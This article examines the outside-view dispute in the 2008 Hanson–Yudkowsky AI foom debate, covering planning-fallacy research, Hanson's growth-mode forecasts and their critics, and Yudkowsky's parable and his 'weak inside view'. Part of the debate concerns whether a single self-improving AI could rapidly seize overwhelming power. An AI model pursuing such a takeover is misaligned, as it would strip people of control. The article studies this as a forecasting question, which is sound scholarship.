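# The outside view dispute in the Hanson–Yudkowsky AI foom debate of 2008

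## The outside view and how it entered the debate

The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI foom debate was an exchange of blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, a small research organisation, was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. Their posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an ebook from MIRI.

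Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how power would shift once machines became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky took seriously the prospect that one AI system would improve its own design and so get better at finding further improvements (recursive self-improvement), and would quickly go from little power to overwhelming power, ahead of everyone else. This event is called "foom" or, more formally, a local hard takeoff, "local" because it happens to a single system or project and "hard" because it happens fast. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but shared across an economy in which know-how leaks between competitors.

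Hanson opened the main debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which no small group can supply alone. One failed team is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky had an explanation for the failure. He argued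 that success depended on how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its next round of improvement, and that human brains had done far better in this respect than Engelbart's laboratory. Hanson's argument is still typical of him in that he looked for a past case resembling the proposed event and asked how it had turned out.

### Two ways to make a forecast

In psychology, taking an outside view means forecasting from the statistics of similar past cases without modelling the details of the present one, while taking an inside view means reasoning about the details and causes of the case at hand. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the standard statement of the distinction. On its account, a forecaster with an inside view considers the plan and its obstacles, constructs scenarios of future progress and extrapolates current trends. A forecaster with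 an outside view picks a class of cases "similar in relevant respects to the present one", looks at how those cases came out, and then tries to place the present case within that spread of outcomes. The chosen class is called the reference class.

Kahneman and Lovallo count extrapolating a current trend as part of the inside view, though some readers may associate it with the outside view. They had no doubt that, of two equally capable forecasters, the one who took the outside view would be far likelier to arrive at a realistic figure, but observed that people overwhelmingly prefer the inside view. They also conceded that the outside view is conservative and "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events", a limit that matters a good deal for AI.

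The distinction between the inside and outside views grew out of a poor forecast by Daniel Kahneman's own team. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the rest, realised that about 40 percent of them had never finished. As far as he could recall, the others had all taken between seven and ten years. He rated the current team slightly below average. The team continued anyway and finished after eight years, but the textbook was never used.

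In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman warned against treating this story as evidence for the method, because the accuracy of Fox's forecast was "surely a fluke". He wrote that the argument for outside views had to be a general one, and that it held only if the forecaster chose the reference class properly. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their dispute on that condition.

Better evidence comes from experiments on the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The average best guess was 33.9 days. The average thesis took 55.5 days, even excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later, and fewer than a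 third of the students met their best guess. More than half also missed the date they had predicted on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

Yudkowsky knew this literature well and recommended it to his readers. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2007) described several of Roger Buehler's later experiments. In one, students named the dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure of finishing an academic project, and 13, 19 and 45 percent finished by those dates, respectively. In another, people who wrote out where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail had made the forecasts less accurate.

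Buehler and colleagues tested whether an outside view would correct people's predictions. They studied 123 students who each had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled the same history, worked out the finishing date it implied for this assignment, and described a plausible way they might finish then.

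| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past had almost no effect by itself. When students linked it to the present task, their optimism disappeared, but their forecasts were no more accurate; they now erred on the late side as often as on the early side. They reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, so a forecast based on their own record would have been far too pessimistic. The experiments therefore support using the outside view to remove optimism about familiar tasks, which is a narrower result than its admirers sometimes suggest. They do not show that it makes individual forecasts more accurate, and they did not test events with few precedents. Buehler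 and colleagues wrote that one reason people ignore their own history is the difficulty of deciding which past experiences count as similar.

Yudkowsky endorsed the outside view only within these limits. He advised asking how long similar projects took and accepting the "hideously long" answer, provided the project is broadly like a set of earlier ones. He objected to applying the method to AI, and had already argued with Hanson about this by 2007.

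### The exchange of October 2005

It took place on extropy-chat, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. On 11 October 2005 Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted a passage on the two views from a book review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and applied it to technology. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that would produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations have taken. Hanson was then using the outside view to question high expectations of technology. Less than three years later he used it to forecast an economy that doubles every week to month.

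Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He held that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source, like rolls of the same die. Analogies fall well short of that, he argued, and people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and that anyone who tried to predict the date would struggle.

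Hanson answered this difficulty with an ingenious reference class, made up of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and insisted that nothing else was similar to it. A forecaster could count how often the predicted event happened and how long it took. Even a forecaster who knew nothing more about AI would then have an estimate of whether and when to expect it.

Yudkowsky (2005), in the same thread, rejected this argument. He objected that Hanson had chosen the class with a good idea of what it would contain, and asked why he shouldn't instead use the class of predictions about technology, or of predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no ready-made list of instances, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would tend to remember whichever prophecies, failed or fulfilled, supported their thesis. The curriculum forecast, he argued,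 had worked because its reference class was obvious. On this account, a real outside view takes little time or effort, since one only has to ask an expert what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious, on the grounds that any list of criteria would only give people more to argue their way around. He may have been right, but without criteria his test rests on common sense, and it cannot settle a disagreement between two people whose common sense differs.

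A few hours later Hanson returned to Kahneman and Lovallo's text. They had asked only that the forecaster treat the problem as "an instance of a broader category", and had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful statistics are available. Hanson argued that one can do statistics on any set of cases. He said that dropping cases because of how they would affect the result may introduce bias, but that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, much as simple linear models often beat sophisticated human intuition.

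Hanson was right that the paper's definition does not require near-identical cases. But a definition that allows broad classes is not evidence that forecasts based on them are accurate. The curriculum teams, the theses and the Christmas shopping were all narrow, repetitive cases, the kind for which Yudkowsky readily accepted the outside view.

### From the mailing list to the main debate

Hanson brought the idea to Overcoming Bias in July 2007 with *Beware the Inside View* (Hanson 2007). He had spent the Fourth of July on a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle, and several times felt sure that he had tried every possible piece in some gap. This suggested that many pieces were missing or that pieces from another puzzle had got into the box. He rejected that conclusion because so many missing or extra pieces were unlikely, and in the end exactly one piece was missing and none were extra. He suggested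 that most ways of overcoming bias work like this, with an outside view overruling an inside one. He closed by asking "what are valid outside views, and what will motivate us to apply them?" He and Yudkowsky had left the first half of that question unresolved in 2005.

They took it up again the following summer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June 2008 | Hanson posts "Outside View of the Singularity", where "singularity" means a switch to a much faster mode of economic growth |
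| 21 June 2008 | Yudkowsky replies with "The Outside View's Domain", partly in the form of a dialogue |
| 12 November 2008 | The main run of posts begins with UberTool and continues into December |
| 18 November 2008 | Yudkowsky posts "The Weak Inside View" and Hanson posts "Setting the Stage" |
| June 2011 | The two debate in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm |
| 2013 | MIRI publishes the ebook |

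The motion in 2011 was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the swing means little, and Hanson attributed it to the advantage contrarians usually have in such debates.

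"Setting the Stage", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in full, is the best short summary of their positions when the main debate began. In it Hanson listed seven points on which they seemed to agree. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved thought now. People might build it by writing code directly or by emulating human brains in software. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would come in the next few decades. Many people said silly things about it, and it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite. Some people should be working out how to make such machines "friendly". The last two points were about method. Mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies, and long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future,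 "but not strongly so", which means that Hanson was claiming rather less for the outside view he advocated than his forecasts might suggest.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which kind of machine would come first. Hanson expected emulations and thought Yudkowsky expected hand-written code. They differed much more over foom. Hanson saw less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent, and Yudkowsky did not contest that figure in the comment that the book reproduces.

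Hanson traced the gap between their views to the ideas each man trusted. He relied mostly on abstractions that growth economists had already applied to many different events. Yudkowsky relied on abstractions he had developed himself, which few other analysts had adopted, so Hanson thought Yudkowsky needed to show why they made a sudden, single, superpowerful AI likelier than it otherwise seemed. Yudkowsky protested that this gave him too much credit, because the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the "intelligence explosion", in which a smart mind makes itself smarter still, and many AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson replied that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of the literature on economic growth, and asked for the best available statement of the case to criticise.

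## How Hanson forecast the next transition from past growth

In June 1998, ten years before the debate, Hanson told a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) that the world economy seemed to have passed through a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval. Output was doubling about every 15 years at the time, and he wrote that within 50 years or so it might start doubling every "one month" to "four years". He developed the idea in a paper that he revised several times up to the end of 2000, and in June 2008 he presented it in a magazine article for engineers and in a post on his blog.

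### The growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses data mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated world output back to one million BC from population figures. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so output must have grown about as fast as population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two others, about 10,000 people at 2 million BC and about half a million at 750,000 BC, for a total of 54 data points.

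He first fitted a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

W is world output, each D is the doubling time of one mode, and each c sets that mode's initial size. Each mode grows at its own fixed rate. A fast mode that starts out tiny has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the slower ones and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent.

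| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 1730 | 58 years | about 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | about 4 | over 6.3 by 2000 |

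The first row measures the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson included as the growth that mattered before humans existed. He conceded that it is not directly comparable with output. The fourth row has no obvious historical meaning, but the model needs it because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Without that row, industry grew about 57 times as fast as farming (860 divided by 15).

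To get rid of the unnamed mode, Hanson combined the terms with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch from the old mode to the new one sharper, and an a close to 0 spreads it over a very long time. Three modes were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent. The value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as much as it displaced it. The doubling times for hunting and farming stayed roughly the same, at 224,000 and 909 years. Industry's fell from 15 years to 6.3, because in this model twentieth-century growth is the middle of a slow transition to industry that would not end until well after 2020.

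In both models, only a handful of the thousands of innovations in history changed the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson suggested that this was because a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Such thresholds would explain why a transition has to wait, but not why the thresholds should be a similar number of doublings apart, and he needed that regular spacing to date the next transition.

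### When, and how fast

Hanson assumed that the number of doublings in each growth mode and the size of each speed-up come from distributions that stay the same over time. If so, past values indicate what the next ones might be.

| | Sum of four exponentials | CES with three modes |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial doubling time | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next doubling time | 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
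| Sample dates for the next mode | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Date if industry lasts as long as brain growth did | 2162 | 2072 |

Several of these dates had already passed when he wrote, and a different way of counting doublings in the CES model moved them to 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a new mode would likely begin within a century. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he called the next transition "perhaps overdue". A transition can be overdue only if the lengths of modes cluster around some typical value, and two or three lengths are very little evidence that they do. If they don't, a mode that has already lasted a long time may be no nearer its end.

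The forecast doubling time depended heavily on the choice of model. The sum model gave a range of three weeks to four years, similar to the range in the June 1998 message, while the CES model, which Hanson preferred, gave one to two and a half weeks. In the summary of a later version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

The best-known figure comes from Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, and its arithmetic looks wrong. Hanson wrote there that past transitions had sped growth up by between 60 and 250 times, and that an economy which doubles in about 15 years would therefore soon double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Using the CES model's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years instead gives nine to 38 days, which accounts for most of the gap. Two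 other numbers in the article fit the same explanation. Hanson counted ten doublings in the industrial era so far, while the sum gives little more than six and the CES model more than nine. He also expected the next transition by about 2075 if industry matched the 16 doublings of brain growth. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, while the CES model gives 2072. Hanson therefore almost certainly calculated the published range from the CES model's doubling time, even though he cited 15 years in the same sentence.

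This matters because nobody has yet observed the world economy doubling in six years, which would take growth of nearly 12 percent a year. The difference also has large effects. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold, and one that doubles every week grows by a factor of more than four quadrillion. At the monthly rate, all the growth of the industrial era so far would take ten months. Hanson accepted that such growth must run into physical limits, probably within a few decades at most.

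Hanson checked the method once, by fitting both models only to data up to 1900. The sum-of-exponentials model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES model predicted 22-fold because it placed the transition to industry 40 years too late, though its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly changed. Hanson concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than transition dates. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the check is weak evidence of how well the models can forecast a mode that hasn't started.

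A harder test is to forecast industrial growth from the earlier modes. Dividing farming's doubling time of 860 years by the two earlier speed-ups, 150 and 270, gives a doubling time of three to six years. The economy settled at about 15, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of three to five. If the farming era had lasted as many doublings as the hunting era, it would have ended about a thousand years later than it did. These errors are not bad for a forecast across such a large change in growth, and a forecaster in 1700 who assumed that growth would continue as before would have done far worse. Today, the same errors could mean a doubling time of three to five months instead of a forecast one month, and would leave the date of the transition almost entirely open.

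### What the transition would look like

Hanson also estimated how long the next transition would take. The shift to farming took a few millennia, when output had been doubling every quarter of a million years, and the shift to industry took a few centuries, when output had been doubling every 900 years. Each transition took much less than one doubling time of the earlier growth mode. Since the current doubling time is about 15 years, the next transition should take "a few years at most". Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

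Past growth rates don't show what would cause the next transition, so Hanson used ordinary economics to look for a cause. He argued that improving a single sector, such as farming, mining or energy, would not be enough, because each is a small part of a rich economy. But wages make up about two-thirds of income, so machines able to do most human work would affect the whole economy. Factories can make such workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would fall at that rate too, and heavier use of computers would make them improve faster. Hanson stressed that the machines would need only to match people at most mental tasks, not to become more intelligent over time, so his explosion does not require recursive self-improvement.

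Hanson forecast a very fast transition, lasting a few years. Later summaries sometimes describe him as an advocate of gradual takeoff, but a few years is gradual only compared with an AI that takes over the world in a few weeks. When he announced a revision of the paper in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) said that he "basically" predicted a "singularity" in the next century. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about who would control this rapid growth.

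### Who gains from a transition

Hanson made a second forecast from much thinner data. In *History of Transition Inequality*, posted the day before his outside-view post, he tried to measure how much the first movers had gained in earlier transitions. After farming reached Europe, Africa and Bali, about 20 to 50 percent of the population descended from the invading farmers and the rest from locals, who had learned the new techniques fast enough to survive. The advantage looked smaller for industry. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from those Western Europeans. He estimated that they had increased their share of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

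He then offered three reasons why the advantage might be shrinking:

- Fewer generations now fit into one doubling time. If a lead lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time before others find similar innovations, the leaders have fewer generations in which to outbreed them. With 25 years to a generation, one doubling took about 9,000 generations among hunters, 34 among farmers, and less than one under industry.
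- Groups have become better at sharing information. Where they can't share it, a new insight spreads only as its holders displace everyone else. Where they can, others copy it.
- Economies depend on one another over larger areas, and it is harder to displace a trading partner than an independent rival. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders.

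Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

This is weaker than the growth forecast. The trend consists of very few cases, and the figures for farming and industry are in different units. Counting descendants also suits farming much better than industry. Hanson noted that Western Europe gained more in output than in descendants. The worry about foom is also about control, which the number of descendants hardly measures.

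Each of the three reasons names a causal mechanism and assumes that it will still operate when the newcomers are machines, which is an inside view by Hanson's own definition. He conceded that the first is "sensitive to changes in generation times". An AI that can copy itself in an hour would fit more than 700 generations into a month-long doubling, and the first reason would then support the opposite conclusion. He called the other two trends relatively robust, but a reader objected in the comments that farming and industrial techniques are easy to copy by looking at them, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. This objection directly challenges the second reason. The third seems the strongest, because even a secretive AI project has to buy its chips and electricity from somebody. The next day, Yudkowsky replied more generally that the causes behind the old statistics would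 no longer hold.

### How good are the early figures?

Much of the later criticism is about the data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) surveyed the evidence on growth before modern times and found most of it extremely unreliable. He mainly criticized a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, whose population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came, as far as Garfinkel could tell, from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. De Long used the same book for the same period, and Hanson used De Long, so the criticism also applies to Hanson's data on the farming era.

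Hanson's figures for the hunting era are less reliable. In *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checks the sources for Hanson's two early population figures. He notes that the figure of 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence about a breeding population, which may be far smaller than the number of people then alive. The figure of half a million seems to be a mistake. Its source multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives about 9.65 million. That would be more than twice Hanson's figure of 4 million for the end of the hunting era, so the population could not have grown steadily in between.

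Errors of this size affect the forecast less than one might expect, because doubling times depend on the logarithm of the ratio between the final and starting populations. Growth from 10,000 to 4 million people is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years over two million years. With ten times as many people at the start, the population would have doubled every 375,000 years, and the speed-up at farming would rise from about 270 to about 440. Dates matter more. If the hunting era began with our own species some 300,000 years ago, again with 10,000 people, the doubling time falls to about 35,000 years and the speed-up to about 40. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether the number of hunters grew steadily at all. If it didn't, the hunting era was not a growth mode with a doubling time that could be measured.

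Roodman also objects that De Long quadrupled the growth of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, even though goods had been improving before 1800 too. Hanson used De Long's preferred series, so two of his ten industrial doublings probably come from this adjustment.

### Separate modes or continuous acceleration

The other criticism is that there may be no modes. In Roodman's model the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy:

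growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero, while each doubling takes less time than the last if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this family and rejected it because its average error was 10 percent and it reached infinity in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. Roodman added random shocks that feed into later growth, and most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the resulting model's predictions. His median date for infinite output is 2047. He doesn't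 believe output will become infinite, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

The model's predictions are too low for 1820, 1870 and 1913 and too high from 1960 onwards, which is the pattern of error that Hanson's modes would lead one to expect. In a comment on Garfinkel's survey, Roodman accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", but he objected to Hanson's approach on theoretical grounds. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that industry was already growing two million years ago but took a long time to become measurable. It also does not explain how the state of an economy at one time produces its growth at the next.

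Garfinkel favoured a break at the industrial revolution, though not necessarily Hanson's neat exponentials. He thought growth in each earlier era was probably irregular, with a rough upper limit. His reasons were mostly historical. Britain industrialised while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress, which is odd if population drives innovation. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, through muscle or firewood, and this limited what they could make or move. When he fitted a curve to population growth up to 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both steady growth and an acceleration nearly as strong as Roodman's.

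Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the same discussion. He agreed that the ancient data were too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them also removes much of the evidence against a smooth curve. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than Roodman's equation, yet they fit badly after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel answered that a transition spreading unevenly between countries need not look like a tidy sum of curves, and that crops from the Americas had given population an unusual push then. Christiano also suggested that continuous growth could look like a jump, because a small part of the economy may outpace the rest for a long time but speed up the total only once it has become large. This is close to what Hanson's model describes, so the two views are harder to tell apart than they appear from their equations.

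Both a smooth curve and a record of two past jumps suggest further acceleration, so the choice between them matters less for the forecast than the argument over it might imply. Garfinkel, who thought the history gave less reason to expect an explosion than others had supposed, still said that a forecaster who was sure of the two jumps should put the chance of another above 50 percent. The smooth curve does not support Hanson's specific estimate of "a week to a month", which comes entirely from the size of the earlier jumps.

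More recent work relies less on ancient history and more on what automation would do to growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30 percent a year, and notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at only about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same threshold and gives about even odds that widespread automation will lead to such growth this century, but warns that the models are untested in such conditions. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, about 30 times as long as the slowest doubling time in Hanson's range.

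## Yudkowsky's limits on the outside view, and Hanson's answers

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will be of the same kind as farming and industry. He ended *Outside View of Singularity* by telling readers to expect "excuses" for why it would be an exception, and compared them to the claim that the old rules did not apply to dot-com companies. Yudkowsky later said that this passage had annoyed him enough to write a parable, because Hanson was questioning in advance the motives of anyone who disagreed.

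### Sleep, death and a candle

The parable starts from Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates argues that opposites come from each other, as waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking. Death is the opposite of life and comes from it, so life must come from death, and the souls of the dead must exist somewhere in the meantime. In *The Outside View’s Domain*, Yudkowsky imagines a Plato who has read Kahneman making this argument, and invents a sceptic called Phaecrinon to oppose him.

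Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different things. Plato replies that managers of late software projects also say their projects are different. When Phaecrinon points out that Kahneman studied cases almost as similar to each other as flips of the same coin, Plato calls this another special excuse. Nobody can refute an outside view defended in this way, because every reason not to apply it is taken as further evidence of bias.

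Phaecrinon then points out that engineers calculated how to build a rocket that would reach the Moon, even though nobody had landed there before and very few of the possible arrangements of metal and fuel would have worked. Plato answers that engineers have a good record with such calculations, so trusting them follows from the outside view. In saying so, he concedes that the rule has limits, and the two must now argue about where those limits are.

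Phaecrinon asks why life should not be like a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light again the next day. Plato thinks it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, since a man grows strong and then weak, as the sun rises and sets, but Phaecrinon does not. Statistics can't help them, because they have to choose a reference class before they can count anything.

Yudkowsky's solution is to ask whether the past cases have the same causes as the new one. Every textbook team faces similar delays, and Christmas shopping changes little from year to year. But a person who always finishes shopping a day before Christmas should not expect to finish a textbook a day before its deadline. This was progress, since in 2005 Yudkowsky had declined to say what makes a reference class obvious. However, the test requires some knowledge of the new case's causes, which the forecaster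 often lacks, and causes can be partly the same. Plato makes good use of the second point, arguing that someone who has only watched people sleep will make a poor forecast of how long a cat sleeps, but that it may still be the best forecast available.

Phaecrinon accepts that sometimes no method works, but he still prefers to argue about causes. Two people who disagree about a mechanism are at least discussing the same thing, and events can eventually prove one of them wrong. If they instead start from different "self-evident" reference classes, they can only repeat themselves, a deadlock Yudkowsky later named "reference class tennis."

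This contrast is too sharp. One can test a reference class by checking how well it would have predicted earlier cases, and nobody can fully test a causal theory of AI takeoff before the takeoff. Yudkowsky has Plato suggest, with no reply from Phaecrinon, that people who argue about causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly", and that either of two conflicting outside views might be more reliable.

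### Does uncertainty favour either view?

Hanson would have preferred plain speaking to a parable. In *Parsing The Parable*, he denied having said that his outside view was the only one, the best one, or enough to overrule every inside view. He thought the two kinds of view were typically "of roughly comparable value". Kahneman and Lovallo made a stronger claim for the outside view, which they expected to be much more realistic than the inside view.

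Hanson agreed that uncertainty makes an outside view less useful. Anyone who compares cases statistically has to decide which cases to include, how to describe them and what kind of model to fit, and people disagree more about these choices when they know less. But he argued that inside views have the same problem. A person who models AI in detail must assign probabilities to many unknown quantities and focus on the few factors that seem most important, and others will dispute those choices too. He therefore saw no general rule that inside views become more valuable as uncertainty grows. He asked for a reviewable inside analysis of how unequal the transition would be. So far he had only seen people point out that nobody could rule out huge inequality.

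This is a good answer to an argument from uncertainty alone, but Yudkowsky's argument was about a change in causes, which can harm one method more than the other. If a courier firm replaces its vans with aircraft, its old delivery times become a poor guide, but anyone who knows how fast aircraft fly can still predict that long-distance deliveries will get faster.

In the comments, Yudkowsky listed four things, any one of which he thought would make it impossible to predict an AI economy's doubling time from that of the human economy:

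- "Fully wraparound" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI can redesign every part of the process that does its designing.
- Thought at the speed of transistors. Elsewhere in the debate he contrasted processors that run at two billion cycles a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second.
- Molecular manufacturing, meaning factories that build things with molecular precision.
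- One mind building another and choosing what it will want.

Hanson replied that economies have always improved their own means of improvement, in more and more ways, and that manufacturing has slowly become more precise. He saw no sharp boundary beyond which comparisons become useless. He wrote that two things are usefully comparable if there is "some useful common abstraction of which they are both examples", and that many useful abstractions in social science do not describe detailed causal structures. He attributed Yudkowsky's doubts to inexperience with the field.

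Hanson's reply counters the idea that self-improvement is entirely new, but it is weaker against the first item on the list. In a post of 23 June that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky explained that science and writing had changed what people think about, and to some extent how they think, but had left the brain itself nearly the same. An AI that redesigned itself would have no such fixed part. Hanson's reply does not address the second item. No earlier transition made individual minds thousands or millions of times faster, so none of his data show what happens when one does.

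In the same post, Yudkowsky objected to the forecast itself. He imagined that the next big innovation might be a superintelligent AI that rewrites its own code, or a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. He guessed that the drugs could cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years. Hanson's method gives about a month in either case, which Yudkowsky thought was far too slow for the AI and far too fast for the drugs. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, covering all the possible causes of the next transition without implying that they would all have the same effect. That makes the forecast consistent but less useful to someone who already expects the cause to be AI, because that person should adjust the estimate and the growth record provides no basis for doing so.

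### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky set out his own position more fully on 18 November 2008, in "The Weak Inside View". He divided forecasting problems into three kinds:

| Problem | Suitable method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each part behaves predictably | Strong inside view: calculate the result | The path of the first Moon rocket |
| Many past cases share the new case's causes, and planners are too optimistic | Outside view: use past results | Finishing a textbook |
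| The causes themselves change | Weak inside view: reason about the causes, and conclude only what they strongly favour | Technical progress once machines do the research |

A weak inside view gives a direction but no numbers. Yudkowsky was willing to say that things should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should halve. He ranked it the least reliable of the three methods and recommended it only where the outside view also fails. He admitted that his account was partly "an argument produced after the conclusion". When he was younger, he used hardware trends to predict when AI would arrive, but he gave this up before he had a theory of why.

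Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double every eighteen months to two years. In 2008 he had no objection to extending the trend to 2015, but he objected when the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. The pace of Moore's law presumably depends on how quickly engineers think, and all of the data come from engineers with human brains. By the far end of Kurzweil's graph, machines that think a million times faster could be designing the chips, so the graph extends the trend to a point where one of its main causes may be gone.

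A machine thinking at a million times human speed would do eighteen months of thinking in 47 seconds. If chips kept improving at the old rate, such machines would spend ten million years of thought each decade to make chips about a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky concluded only that progress should be faster than before, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it turned out slower. He did not conclude that chips would double in speed every 47 seconds, since experiments and factories take time however fast anyone thinks. He also allowed that computing power might shoot up to its physical limits and stop there.

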